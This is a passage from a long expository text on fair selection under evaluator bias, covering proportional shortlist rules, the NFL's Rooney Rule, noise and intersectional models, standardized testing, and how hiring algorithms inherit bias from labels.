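If true values in both groups come from the same distribution, a simpler rule almost works. The correct ranking then mixes the two groups at random, so every top portion contains, on average, affected-group candidates in proportion to their share of the pool. With equal groups of 500, the best 100 include 50 from the affected group on average, and between 41 and 59 about 95 percent of the time. This holds for any continuous distribution and does not depend on β.

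Celis and colleagues prove that when candidates' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, requiring each group to have a proportional share of every top part of a long ranking recovers nearly all the value lost to bias. This result requires that the weights not fall too steeply from one place to the next. The logarithmic weights above fall slowly enough, but weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on put too much weight on the first few places, where the correct mix of groups varies most.

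With 500 candidates in each group, 100 places of equal weight and β = 2, no affected-group candidate can appear to be worth more than 0.5. About 250 comparison-group candidates are worth more than that, so the comparison group gets all 100 places. The evaluator selects the top fifth of that group, with values from 0.8 to 1 and an average of 0.90. If she has to give half the places to the affected group, she selects the top tenth of each group, with values from 0.9 to 1 and an average of 0.95, which is the same average an unbiased evaluator would achieve.

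The same arithmetic shows what happens if the employer reserves a different number of places:

| Places reserved for the affected group | Average true value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.902 |
| 10 | 0.918 |
| 30 | 0.942 |
| 50 | 0.950 |
| 70 | 0.942 |
| 100 | 0.900 |

A single reserved place, as in the original Rooney Rule, has almost no effect on a list this long, but it can be too strong a correction on a very short one. In a search with 100 comparison-group and 30 affected-group applicants, the affected group's proportional share of a two-person shortlist is 0.46 of a place, so reserving a whole place guarantees the group more than twice that share. This is one reason the rule can lower the quality of a short list when the affected group is small.

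The proof for evenly spread values does not cover distributions without a ceiling. Celis and colleagues got similar results in simulations based on citation counts, which have a long upper tail. A later theorem covers selection from any continuous distribution if the pool is large and the employer selects at least a fixed fraction of it.

### What a constraint costs when there is no bias

If the two pools really are equal and the evaluator is unbiased, the proportional rule barely lowers the average true value of the shortlist. It changes the selection only when the best 100 happen to include fewer than 50 affected-group candidates. The evaluator then has to replace a few people just above the cutoff with others just below it. In the example, this lowers the average by roughly 0.0002.

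The rule lowers average value much more if the pools differ. Suppose the evaluator is unbiased and affected-group candidates really are worth half as much as the others, with values spread between 0 and 0.5. She would see the same scores as the biased evaluator with β = 2. Without a rule, she would select people worth 0.90 on average. Reserving half the places would reduce this to 0.71. The rule therefore raises average value by 0.05 if bias explains the whole gap in scores and lowers it by 0.19 if bias explains none of it. An employer who cared only about average value, and thought these the only two possibilities, would need to be about 79 percent sure that bias was the cause to favor the rule.

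The possible gain and loss are closer in size when the gap is small. With β = 1.1, the rule gains about 0.009 if the gap is bias and loses about 0.009 if it is real. Celis and colleagues rightly stress that an employer can use a proportional rule without estimating β, which is an advantage over asking interviewers for scores and then rescaling them. But the employer still has to know that the pools are equal.

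### Indian entrance exams

Celis and colleagues tested the rule on realistic distributions, using the scores of 384,977 candidates in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of elite engineering colleges. About a quarter of the candidates were women. Women averaged 21 points and men averaged 31, and the top score was 424.

The researchers fitted a curve to each group's scores and treated the scores as true values. For each setting, they ran 5,000 simulations, each time drawing a pool of 1,000 candidates, discounting the women's scores by a β of 1, 2 or 4, and ranking the top 100. With bias, the rule produced a ranking close to the best possible when the required share was set correctly, and it raised quality at any share up to the women's proportion of the pool. With no bias, it lowered quality only slightly unless the required share was very high. The researchers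 added the bias themselves, so the simulations provide no evidence that anyone undervalues women, but they do show that the rule can work even when the groups differ modestly.

In a second simulation, Celis and colleagues compared a constraint on the existing places with a policy that the institutes introduced in 2018. The policy created extra places for women, so that women made up at least 14 percent of each programme and men lost no places. A programme with 100 places and usually 10 women would add about five. The researchers assumed that a woman would do better at college than a man with the same score, because girls in India face more obstacles at school. To reflect this, they multiplied women's scores by about 1.076 (after shifting the scale to avoid negative scores), the factor that made women's and men's average scores equal.

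Under this assumption, requiring between 11 and 19.4 percent women raised the average potential of admitted students, with the best result at 15 percent. Adding extra places lowered the average, and produced a lower average than a constraint that admitted the same number of students. The extra places were meant to admit more women, not to raise the average, so the lower average does not mean the policy failed.

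The best share for women was well below their quarter of the pool, and a fully proportional rule would have lowered quality. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 39 against 52 for men. Equal averages are therefore not enough to justify a proportional share in a highly selective competition.

All of this depends on whether the adjustment is right. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that if exam scores measure potential accurately, any scheme that admits more women must lower the average potential of those admitted. Comparing the later grades of men and women admitted with the same score would be a much better way to set the adjustment factor than assuming that the two groups have equal averages.

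### People in more than one affected group

A Black woman may face bias both as a woman and as a Black person. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) assumes that the two discounts multiply, so if β is 1.5 for one group and 2 for the other, it is 3 for someone in both. The paper examines whether separate minimums for women and for Black candidates can correct the selection.

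Suppose 250 Black women, 250 Black men, 250 White women and 250 White men apply for 500 places, and values in each group are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An unbiased employer would select the best half of each group, whose average value is 0.75. A proportional rule for each affected group requires at least 250 women and at least 250 Black people. Because each Black woman counts towards both minimums, an extremely biased employer can meet them by selecting virtually all the White men and Black women. White women and Black men then get almost no places, and the average value of the people selected is only 0.50.

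In this model, the average true value of the people selected depends on the rule as follows:

| Bias against each group | No rule | Separate minimums | A minimum for each combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 2 | 0.691 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| Extreme | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

Mehrotra and colleagues prove that separate minimums always fall short when both groups face bias and all four combinations are reasonably common. In an example like this one, with extreme bias, even the best separate minimums recover at most about 8/9 of the achievable value. Near-proportional minimums for each combination recover almost all of it in a large pool, whatever the size of the biases.

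At β = 2, however, separate minimums recover about 95 percent of the loss. They still fall short, as the theorem shows, but the shortfall is serious only when bias is far stronger than the callback studies suggest. Minimums for each combination also need a long shortlist, because three characteristics with two categories each make eight combinations, which is more than most shortlists have places.

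### Do panels learn?

A rule might also reduce the bias itself. A panel that shortlists affected-group candidates gets to see how good they are, and a panel that never shortlists any cannot find out. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, built a model of this process. The panel's discount varies from round to round, and 1/β averages a/(a + b), where b is fixed and a changes after every round:

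new a = old a × (true value of the shortlist / perceived value of the shortlist)

Suppose a and b are both 5, so 1/β averages 0.5. The panel shortlists ten people worth 1 each, including one from the affected group whom it perceived as worth 0.5. The ratio of actual to perceived value is 10/9.5, which raises a to 5.26 and the average of 1/β to 0.513. If the shortlist includes nobody from the affected group, the ratio is 1 and the panel learns nothing.

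With the rule, the guaranteed speed of learning depends on the length of the shortlist and the affected group's share of applicants, but not on the total number of applicants. Without the rule, learning slows roughly in proportion to the number of applicants, because a biased panel is less likely to shortlist anyone from the affected group when more people apply.

The bias shrinks because the model assumes that affected-group candidates always turn out better than the panel expected and that the panel sees their true value without error. Real performance records, however, can mislead. A biased manager in the French supermarket chain who saw minority cashiers work slowly would have had little reason to change his mind.

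Celis, Hays and colleagues also ran an experiment with 76 people recruited online. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw 100 tiles, half red and half blue, and picked ten, earning more if their tiles had higher true values. The displayed values were slightly noisy, and those of the blue tiles were also cut by a third (β = 1.5). After each round, participants saw the true values of their picks. About half of the participants had to include at least one blue tile.

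Over the last 15 rounds, people under the rule picked 4.0 blue tiles on average and the others picked 2.5, when the ideal was about five. The rule group picked more even without the compulsory tile, but their selections were worth about 2 percent less. If the rule had simply helped people learn the true discount, their selections should have been worth more. Perhaps they learned that blue tiles were undervalued but not by how much, and so picked some poor ones. The participants also had no prejudice to overcome, since the bias was in the display. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that a rule changes habits and weaker evidence that it improves judgement.

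### The record in American football

The National Football League has the longest public record of such a rule. When it began requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching vacancy, about 70 percent of players were Black but only three of the 32 teams had minority head coaches, according to the American Economic Association (2021). That number rose to seven in 2006 and eight in 2011 but had fallen to four by 2019, according to the football writer Peter King.

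The Rooney Rule's longer-run results look poor. New America's *The Rooney Rule Didn't Solve the NFL's Hiring Issues* counts 18 African American hires in 121 openings between the rule's introduction and early 2022, or 15 percent. In the 2026 hiring round, teams filled ten vacancies without hiring a Black coach, which left three in the league, according to the Associated Press's *Goodell* (2026). At a steady rate of 15 percent, about one in five rounds of ten hires would include no Black coach, so that year alone does not show that matters got worse. Still, the required interviews guaranteed little. By then teams had to interview at least two minority candidates per vacancy, and the league's commissioner, Roger Goodell, said he believed all ten teams had interviewed more, as Steinbach reports in *NFL to Reevaluate Rooney Rule After One Minority Coach Hired This Cycle*.

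Counts like these cannot show what would have happened without the rule. DuBois (2016), in *The Impact of "Soft" Affirmative Action Policies on Minority Hiring*, compared the change in head coach hiring with the change in jobs that the rule did not then cover: coordinators, who run a team's offence or defence, and college head coaches (DuBois, Oxford University Press blog, 2016). Minority hiring rose more where the rule applied, and the difference was statistically significant. This is better evidence than a simple count because it accounts for a general trend towards diversity. But teams hire only about half a dozen head coaches a year, so a few decisions can change the result. Coordinators are also an imperfect comparison, since promoting a minority coordinator to head coach removes one from the comparison group. The rule probably helped in its early years, but the gains seem not to have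 lasted.

The NFL has kept adding to the Rooney Rule. It now includes requirements for in-person interviews and coordinator jobs, and teams can earn extra draft picks under it (VAVEL, *How NFL Teams Earn Extra Third Round Draft Picks Under Rooney Rule*, 2026).

### Token interviews, unequal pools and stigma

The league's rule differs from the constraints in the theorems because it reserves interviews, not jobs. When Florida's attorney general challenged the rule's legality, the league replied that the rule does not permit teams to hire by race, according to PBS's *Florida issues subpoena to the NFL over the Rooney Rule*. A team that has already chosen its coach can therefore comply by holding interviews that cannot affect the result.

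Coaches have complained about sham interviews for years. OnLabor's *The Rooney and Mansfield Rules* describes how a group that monitors the NFL's hiring concluded that the Oakland Raiders had held two of them after their owner had spoken to the coach he wanted. The league disagreed and imposed no penalty. Brian Flores, a former head coach of the Miami Dolphins, sued the league and three teams in 2022. *NFL, Brian Flores Fight Over Sealed League Diversity Documents* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the case as still going in November 2026, when the two sides were fighting over sealed notes from a league diversity event. Rhim, Kahler and Reid (2026) discussed the Rooney Rule with more than 20 coaches for *'I don't want to be the Rooney'*, whose headline describes the rule as one that coaches consider rigged against them.

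Celis and her co-authors accept this objection in both of their 2020 papers. A manager determined not to hire from a group can ignore any shortlist, and a panel that does not take a candidate seriously will learn nothing from her. Supporters can reply that a token interview takes little effort from the team and occasionally changes a mind, but the candidate still loses time and suffers embarrassment. Token compliance is harder when the list determines the outcome, as with exam admissions, or when the rule applies to a search ranking before anyone has a favourite.

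A rule for the last stage also cannot add people whom earlier stages have removed. In a study of three decades of coaching careers, White coaches were no more likely than minority coaches in the same position to become head coaches, but nearly twice as likely to become coordinators, according to the GW School of Business. The McDonough School of Business, where another of the researchers worked, puts the coordinator advantage at 114 percent and says that 70 percent of promotions to head coach come from coordinator jobs. By this account, the rule targeted the wrong stage. The researchers wanted to extend it to coordinators, which the league has since done. In the model, this would enlarge the affected group's pool, which makes a rule at the next stage more likely to raise quality.

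Critics also worry that colleagues will assume that anyone who benefited from a rule is less able. The accuracy of that assumption depends on the same facts as the rule's effect on quality. In the example with 500 candidates per group and β = 2, everyone selected under the proportional rule is worth at least 0.9, whichever group they belong to, so the assumption would be wrong. It would be accurate on average if the pools really differed. People may believe it in either case, and a candidate who suspects that she is there to fill a quota may not want the interview. Anthony Lynn, a Black head coach in the NFL at the time, made a related objection to a proposed change to the Rooney Rule, saying that "You can't make people hire someone" they don't want, as quoted in Bleacher Report's *Anthony Lynn on Rooney Rule Changes*. He preferred to widen the pool beyond coordinators.

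There is much less evidence on companies, although Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and others have adopted versions of the rule. Companies keep most of their hiring decisions private, and those that adopt the rule often change their recruitment in other ways at the same time. A large employer could settle much of the argument by applying the rule to a random half of its vacancies, then comparing who got the jobs and how well they performed.

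## What if the bias is not a fixed discount?

The fixed-discount model assumes that evaluators judge the comparison group perfectly and divide everyone else's value by the same β. Real evaluators make random errors about everyone, and probably larger ones about people whose schools and careers they don't know well. They may undervalue a group more in some circumstances than in others, and candidates may change their behaviour in response to the treatment they expect. A remedy that works against a fixed discount can fail or backfire when the gap has one of these other causes.

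### Noisier judgements

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) drop the discount. In their model, true values follow the same bell curve in both groups, and the evaluator is right about each group on average but makes larger random errors about one of them. They call this implicit variance because evaluators are often unaware of it. One possible cause is inexperience. Only one of France's 40 largest companies had a female chief executive between 2016 and 2020, so people who appoint chief executives there have had little practice at judging women for the job.

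Suppose the two groups are the same size and true values average 70 in both, with a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 for the comparison group and 10 for the affected group. If she ignores this difference, she picks the highest perceived values. If she adjusts for it, she uses the formula for statistical discrimination and pulls each score towards the average, by more when the score is less reliable. A perceived value of 90 then becomes 86 for a comparison-group candidate and 80 for an affected-group candidate. The selection rates are:

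| Share of all applicants selected | Evaluator adjusts for noise? | Affected group | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | No | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 10% | Yes | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| 90% | No | 87.4% | 92.6% |
| 90% | Yes | 92.6% | 87.4% |

Large errors give more candidates from the affected group very high or very low scores. If the evaluator doesn't adjust for these errors, the group's candidates get more than their share of places when places are scarce, and more than their share of rejections when nearly everyone gets in. Adjusting for the errors moves their scores towards the middle and reverses both results. If the employer takes exactly half of the applicants, there is no gap between the groups with or without the adjustment.

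Suppose a rule makes the evaluator select 10 percent of each group. If she had been ignoring the noise, the average true value of the people she selects rises from 83.6 to 84.1. If she had been adjusting for it, the average falls from 84.2 to 84.1. Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal rates help an evaluator who ignores noise unless she selects exactly half. A longer version, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021), also proves a limit on how much equal rates can lower this average for an evaluator who adjusts.

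Equal selection rates improve quality, but when places are scarce and the evaluator ignores noise, they also take places away from the affected group, and a minimum share for that group alone would change nothing. Emelianov and colleagues reply that when the noise comes from lack of experience, the relevant evaluator is usually one who adjusts for it. This is only partly convincing, because someone who has met few members of a group is also unlikely to know how unreliable her judgements of them are.

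Noise can also hide a discount. In the example, if the evaluator ignored the noise and marked every affected-group candidate down by 3.8 points, she would select 10 percent of each group. Her selection rates would look fair even though she undervalued the affected group on average.

The advice is more complicated when selection has a second stage. Emelianov and colleagues model a shortlist followed by interviews that reveal true value. Equal shortlisting rates raise the quality of the final selection if the shortlist is barely longer than the number of jobs or includes more than half of the applicants. For shortlists between those lengths, equal rates can lower quality, though by no more than 2 percent in the simulations. They can also make the final selection less equal.

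All this assumes equal pools. In the Indian entrance exam scores, men had more of the top results. When the researchers added random errors to those scores, selecting men and women at equal rates raised the average by up to about 30 percent if the errors in women's scores were very large, but lowered it by about 2 percent if the errors were similar for both sexes.

### Where a discount might come from

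In a model with noise alone, evaluators are right on average. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why evaluators' estimates might be systematically too low. Its explanation combines the effort of gathering information with a fear of overrating people.

They start with one candidate of true value v and ask what scores x an evaluation might produce. Many distributions of scores have the same average error. Following a standard principle from statistics, they choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This choice adds no assumptions beyond the size of the error. If error means the squared distance (x − v)², the result is a bell curve centred on v.

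They then reverse the problem, so that the evaluation minimizes the average error while keeping the entropy of the scores at or above τ. A high τ means that information about the candidate is hard to get, perhaps because the interviewer doesn't speak her language well or has never heard of her university. As τ falls, the scores concentrate around the true value, and as it rises, they spread out until they carry no information.

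Next comes the fear of overrating. An employer who hires a weak candidate will notice, but one who turns away a strong candidate may never find out. The model therefore multiplies the error by a number r, at least 1, whenever the score is too high:

error = r × (x − v)² if x is above v, and (x − v)² otherwise

Finally, they average this error over everyone in a group, because true values vary. Under fairly general conditions there is exactly one solution, in which

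share of scores near x is proportional to e^(−I(x)/T)

Here I(x) is the average error from giving the score x, and T is a number that rises with τ.

For a single candidate the average score works out as

v − √(T/π) × (1 − 1/√r)

For a candidate worth 70, with r = 4 and T = 200, two-thirds of the possible scores are too low, and the average is 66. If better information halves the spread of the scores, T falls to 50 and the average rises to 68, even though the evaluator is just as afraid of overrating her. With perfect information the discount would vanish. An employer might therefore reduce bias without changing anyone's attitudes. In the fixed-discount model, learning more about a candidate does not change β.

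But the effect of τ depends on the distribution of true values. If they follow a bell curve and r is above 1, the group's average score falls when information is harder to obtain. If they follow a power law, the average rises, because scores have a floor and can only spread upwards.

Celis and colleagues tested the model on exam scores and on citations of scientific papers. They treated the comparison group's scores as true values, adjusted τ and r, and measured how closely the result matched the affected group's scores. They did the same with a fixed discount and with extra noise, allowing a constant shift in each. The table gives the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

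| Data | τ and r | Fixed discount | Extra noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian entrance exam, by official social category | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Indian entrance exam, by gender | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Citations, by gender of first author | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The new model fits the citation data clearly better than the older models do, but at least one older model fits the exam data about as well. Dropping either parameter makes the fit worse. The method assumes that both groups have the same true values and counts every difference as an evaluation error, so these results don't show that the gaps are bias. The parameters are also hard to interpret. Celis and colleagues suggest that r could stand for unequal access to test preparation, which is unrelated to an evaluator's fear of overrating anyone.

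They then used the parameters fitted to the exam to compare four remedies: selecting equal numbers from each group, selecting in proportion to group size, changing r by 50 percent, and changing τ by 50 percent. They associated r with structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same questions, and τ with training for interviewers. Each remedy worked better than the others for some combination of group sizes and number of places.

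Two assumptions weaken that result. The 50 percent change in τ is arbitrary, and nobody knows how much interviewer training would produce it. The simulation also ranked candidates correctly within each group, so a quota always picked the best people from the affected group. Random errors would disrupt that ranking, and quotas would do less well.

### Should universities drop standardised tests?

Many American universities stopped requiring the SAT and ACT, the main admissions tests, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The University of California then dropped them altogether, while MIT brought its requirement back in 2022. Critics say the tests keep out poorer students who never take them, but defenders say they help universities recognise talent at unfamiliar schools.

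*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) combines both arguments in one model. A university sees several noisy signals of each applicant's ability, such as grades, references and a test score. It knows each signal's average bias and corrects for it completely. It can't correct for noise, so it pulls its estimates for applicants with less reliable signals towards the average. A selective university therefore admits too few people from the group it knows less about, even after removing the average bias.

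The reliability of several signals is easy to combine. Define the precision of a signal as 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and add up the precisions. The weight on an applicant's own record, the λ of statistical discrimination, is then

λ = total precision / (total precision + 1/variance of true values)

Suppose again that true values have a standard deviation of 10 and the groups are the same size. Errors in grades have a standard deviation of 10 for the comparison group and 20 for the affected group, while errors in the test have a standard deviation of 10 for both. With the test, λ is 0.67 for the comparison group and 0.56 for the affected group. Without the test, λ falls to 0.5 and 0.2. If the university has places for a tenth of all potential applicants and everyone can take the test, dropping the test cuts the affected group's share of places from 45 to 25 percent.

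The case for dropping the test depends on who can take it. In this example, if everyone in the comparison group takes the test, dropping it raises the affected group's share only if fewer than about 39 percent of the affected group can take it. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, but its value depends on how informative the other signals are.

They also ran simulations based on students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997, using later university grades as true value. The affected group is students from less privileged high schools, who make up half of the pool. In the results below, 40 percent of this group and all of the other students take the test.

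| Information besides the test | Who skips the test | Affected group's share, with test → without | Average grade, with test → without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school class rank | A random 60% | 23.7% → 35.7% | 3.38 → 3.33 |
| High school class rank | Those with the least chance of admission | 40.8% → 35.7% | 3.42 → 3.33 |
| First-year university grades | A random 60% | 29.4% → 52.4% | 3.66 → 3.74 |
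| First-year university grades | Those with the least chance of admission | 52.5% → 52.4% | 3.76 → 3.74 |

The same rate of test-taking can support either side. The requirement excludes few strong candidates if students skip the test because they would not get in anyway, but many if they skip it because of cost or distance. Both explanations are probably partly true. Garg and colleagues cite research by Joshua Hyman, who found that for every ten poor students who take a test and score well enough for college, another five would score well enough but never take one. Some American states give the test free to all public school students, which removes the barrier while still providing test scores. That seems a better first step than keeping the requirement unchanged or abolishing it.

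Universities also affect each other's applicants. If a popular university requires the test and a less popular one doesn't, good students who are sure of a place at the less popular one may not bother with the test, while weaker students take it because it is their only chance of a place. The more popular university can then end up with the weaker intake.

### When several institutions share a bias

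An applicant whom one institution undervalues can apply to another, which may undervalue her too. Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, model two institutions that apply the same discount β. All applicants prefer the first, which judges them on one quality. The second uses a weighted average of that quality and an unrelated one.

In their main example, the groups are the same size, each institution has places for a tenth of all applicants, and β is about 1.18. If both institutions judge the same quality, the affected group's selection rate is 51 percent of the comparison group's. That figure falls to 33 percent when the shared quality has a weight of 0.4, and their formula gives 22 percent when the institutions judge entirely different things.

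The affected group fares worse when the second institution uses a different criterion from the first, because it then starts at the top of a new list, where the discount again excludes nearly everyone in the affected group. If it used the same criterion, it would select from further down the same list, where the discount excludes a smaller proportion of the group.

Kumar and Vishnoi work out two ways to raise this figure to four-fifths of its benchmark, the value it would have if both institutions judged the same quality. Raising the shared weight from 0.4 to 0.64 would lift the figure from 33 to about 41 percent. Reducing β from 1.18 to about 1.10 would lift it to about 55 percent. The second target is higher because a smaller discount also raises the benchmark, from 51 to about 69 percent. Reserving places at each institution in proportion to group size would equalise the rates. The advice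 to align criteria holds only for moderate bias. With β above 1.25 in this example, the first institution admits nobody from the affected group, and closer alignment can make the overall gap larger.

Alignment can also hurt a group when there is no discount. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) assumes that every college ranks the groups fairly but that the colleges agree more about applicants from one group than from the other. Imagine two colleges that would each accept 20 percent of either group. If they agree completely about a group, 20 percent of its members get a place somewhere. If their judgements are unrelated, 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent do, because an applicant rejected by one college still has a 20 percent chance at the other.

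A group can be in this position if its members submit test scores more often, or if colleges use the same software to assess them. Making evaluations more similar for everyone therefore differs from making them more similar for one group. Castera and colleagues find that when colleges agree more about any group, more students in every group get their first choice, but more members of that group get no place.

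### Candidates who expect less

In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) model bias in what candidates expect after selection, not in the selection itself. The institution ranks everyone correctly on merit, which depends partly on effort, but members of the affected group expect a place to be worth less to them, perhaps because they expect lower pay. Celis and colleagues note that American women earned about 83 percent of what men earned in 2021. Each candidate weighs her effort, which is lost if she fails, against her chance of success multiplied by the value she expects from the place.

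Suppose that candidates start out equally able but differ in how much they value a place, measured by the most effort they would spend to be sure of getting one. These values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in the comparison group and from 0 to 85 in the affected group. If the groups are the same size and there are places for a tenth of all candidates, the effort required in a large competition settles at about 83, the level that only a tenth of candidates think is worthwhile. About 17 percent of the comparison group and 3 percent of the affected group get places.

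The first institution in Kumar and Vishnoi's example admits the two groups at exactly these rates. Admission rates alone cannot distinguish an evaluator's discount from lower expectations among candidates. A correspondence study could, because it would find no unequal treatment of equal applications if lower expectations were the cause.

A quota works differently here. If each group competes for its own tenth of places, the required effort becomes 90 in the comparison group and 76.5 in the affected group. The average merit of those admitted rises slightly, from about 82.7 to 83.3, but those admitted from the affected group now actually have less merit by the institution's measure. The more direct remedy is to make the place worth the same to both groups, for example by paying them equally.

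The model assumes that people calculate their chances well and respond only to rewards. It also assumes that bias lowers effort, but candidates with few alternatives may value a place more than others do and work harder for it, as Celis and colleagues acknowledge. The French supermarket study supports the idea that bias can lower effort, although its cashiers were responding to their current managers, not to distant rewards.

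### Which advice survives?

Proportional selection rates always bring the groups' chances closer together, but who gains, and whether quality improves, depends on the cause of the gap. For a selective institution with equally able pools, the models imply:

| Cause of the gap | Affected group's share | Average quality of those selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed discount | Rises | Rises |
| More noise, which the evaluator ignores | Falls | Rises |
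| More noise, which the evaluator adjusts for | Rises | Falls slightly |
| Lower expected rewards | Rises | Changes little |

Collecting better information about each candidate is safer advice. It raises quality in the models with noise and shrinks the discount that comes from fear of overrating candidates. If the discount is fixed, it does no harm. But it can lower the affected group's share if the evaluator had been ignoring noise, and it backfires if good candidates lack the means to supply the information.

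Comparing how well the selected people perform is much less reliable. Under a fixed discount, the people selected from the affected group are usually better than the others selected, because they had to meet a higher standard. Noise has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with 10 percent selected, if the evaluator ignores noise, those from the affected group are worth 81.6 on average and the others 86.9. If she adjusts for it, the averages are 83.4 and 84.7. An investigator who expected a fixed discount would read either result as favouritism towards the affected group, although in the second case that group gets fewer places.

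An employer could learn more by comparing jobs that reject nearly everyone with jobs that accept most applicants. A fixed discount lowers the affected group's chances in both. Noise favours one group in the selective jobs and the other group in the less selective ones. The comparison would need applicants with similar records, because different people apply for different jobs, but a large employer already has the data.

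## What does an algorithm learn from biased decisions?

Engineers build applicant-ranking software from the same records that could show how an employer treats its applicants. For each past case, they need features, such as qualifications and previous jobs, and a label, the outcome they want to predict. In supervised learning, a program finds the formula that predicts the labels from the features with the least error, then applies it to new applicants. Most commercial hiring algorithms seem to work this way (Li, Raymond and Bergman 2025, *Hiring as Exploration*).

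Bias can enter a model in several ways, which don't all skew its predictions in the same direction. Managers may have marked down one group in the ratings that serve as labels. A feature may understate a group's ability, as a lukewarm reference from a biased referee would. The choice of target also matters. At the retail chain where women got better ratings than men for performance but worse ones for potential, a model trained to predict potential would rank women lower than one trained to predict performance. Finally, the data may leave out most of the people whom recruiters rejected.

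### Ratings as labels

If a recruiter with a bias factor β of 1.2 rates every applicant, an affected-group applicant with a true value of 60 gets a label of 50, while an equally good comparison-group applicant gets 60. If the features include group membership, or proxies that reveal it, the formula with the least error on these labels predicts 50 for the first applicant and 60 for the second. The model then ranks applicants just as Kleinberg and Raghavan's biased committee would, and a shortlist rule would affect both rankings in the same way.

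Testing the model on cases held back from training, the usual check, won't expose this fault, because the labels in those cases carry the same discount. A model that correctly predicted 60 for both applicants would get a worse test score than one that reproduced the discount.

How much of the discount the model reproduces depends on the proxies for group in its data. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the only proxy is a type of college that 80 percent of the affected group and 20 percent of the comparison group attended. Among people worth 60, the affected group is labeled 50 and the comparison group 60, so the labels of those who attended such a college average 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52, and the labels of the rest average 58. The model's predictions then average 53.2 for the affected group and 56.8 for the comparison group, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 3.6. Comparison-group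 members who attended that type of college also lose out. With no proxies, the model would predict 55 for everyone worth 60, and its ranking would be fair even though it learned from biased labels.

### When only the people hired have labels

Engineers can train an algorithm to predict later performance, such as sales, instead of recruiters' ratings. But the employer sees performance only for the people it hired, and a biased recruiter chose them.

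With β = 1.2 and a hiring bar of 60, an affected-group applicant needs a true value of 72 to be hired. Suppose applicants from both groups have identical CVs and true values spread evenly from 40 to 80, and the recruiter can tell them apart by something missing from the database, such as how they come across in conversation. He hires comparison-group applicants with true values of 60 to 80, who average 70, and affected-group applicants with true values of 72 to 80, who average 76. A model trained on these hires and given only the CV and the group will therefore predict 70 for the comparison group and 76 for the affected group. Applicants with this CV average 60 in both groups, so both predictions are too high, and the larger error favours the affected group.

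*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls this bias reversal and proves that, under its assumptions, the predictions for a group rise or stay the same as the recruiter becomes more biased against it. At β = 1.3, the affected group's hires would average 79. Above 1.33, the recruiter would hire no one from that group, so the model would have no data on its hires to learn from. Conversely, if recruiters lower the bar for a group, its hires look weaker, and the model ranks later applicants from that group lower.

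Reversal depends on the recruiter knowing something useful that the database leaves out. A model with all the recruiter's information could predict each person's performance correctly, whatever hiring threshold that person faced. Reversal also depends on an unbiased measure of performance. If managers with the same β of 1.2 rate the new employees, the affected group's 76 becomes 63 and the group falls behind again. Even an objective measure can mislead, as the French cashiers' scanning speeds would have.

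The table shows what a model would predict for the applicants in this example under different labels.

| Label | People in the data | Comparison group | Affected group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiter's rating | All applicants | 60 | 50 |
| Whether the recruiter hired the person | All applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Performance, with zero for anyone not hired | All applicants | 35 | 15 |
| Performance | People hired | 70 | 76 |
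| Manager's rating of performance | People hired | 70 | 63 |

Only one of the five labels favours the affected group. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model inherits the bias if engineers train it on the hiring decision itself or record a zero outcome for the people rejected.

They illustrated the theory with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, deleting some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias against Black people. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer Black people in its high-risk half, while a model trained on the decision to search put more Black people there. Because the researchers simulated the bias, the results don't show which pattern is more common in practice.

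### Can a fairness constraint repair the labels?

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to trained models. They asked whether a rule about how a model treats two groups could make it more accurate when it is trained on biased labels. They assumed that each person is either good or poor, and that some good people in the affected group are randomly mislabelled as poor.

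Imagine 1,000 applicants from the comparison group and 500 from the affected group. In each group, half of the applicants look strong on their features. Of those who look strong, 80 percent are good, and of those who look weak, 20 percent are. The most accurate rule accepts everyone who looks strong. Now suppose managers record half of the good affected-group applicants as poor:

| Affected-group applicants | Recorded as good | Recorded as poor |
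| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 who look strong | 100 | 150 |
| 250 who look weak | 25 | 225 |

When managers mislabel more than 37.5 percent of the good people in the affected group, most of those who look strong have the label "poor", so the rule with the fewest apparent errors rejects the entire group. Below that level, ordinary training still finds the accurate rule. A moderate amount of bias that would distort a ranking can therefore leave a yes-or-no decision accurate.

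Blum and Stangl recommend a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of the people recorded as good in each group. The accurate rule satisfies this constraint because it accepts 400 of 500 such people in the comparison group and 100 of 125 in the affected group, or 80 percent of each. The model could reject the entire affected group only if it also rejected the entire comparison group. Rejecting everyone would produce 625 apparent errors, against 375 for the accurate rule, so training now leads to the accurate rule.

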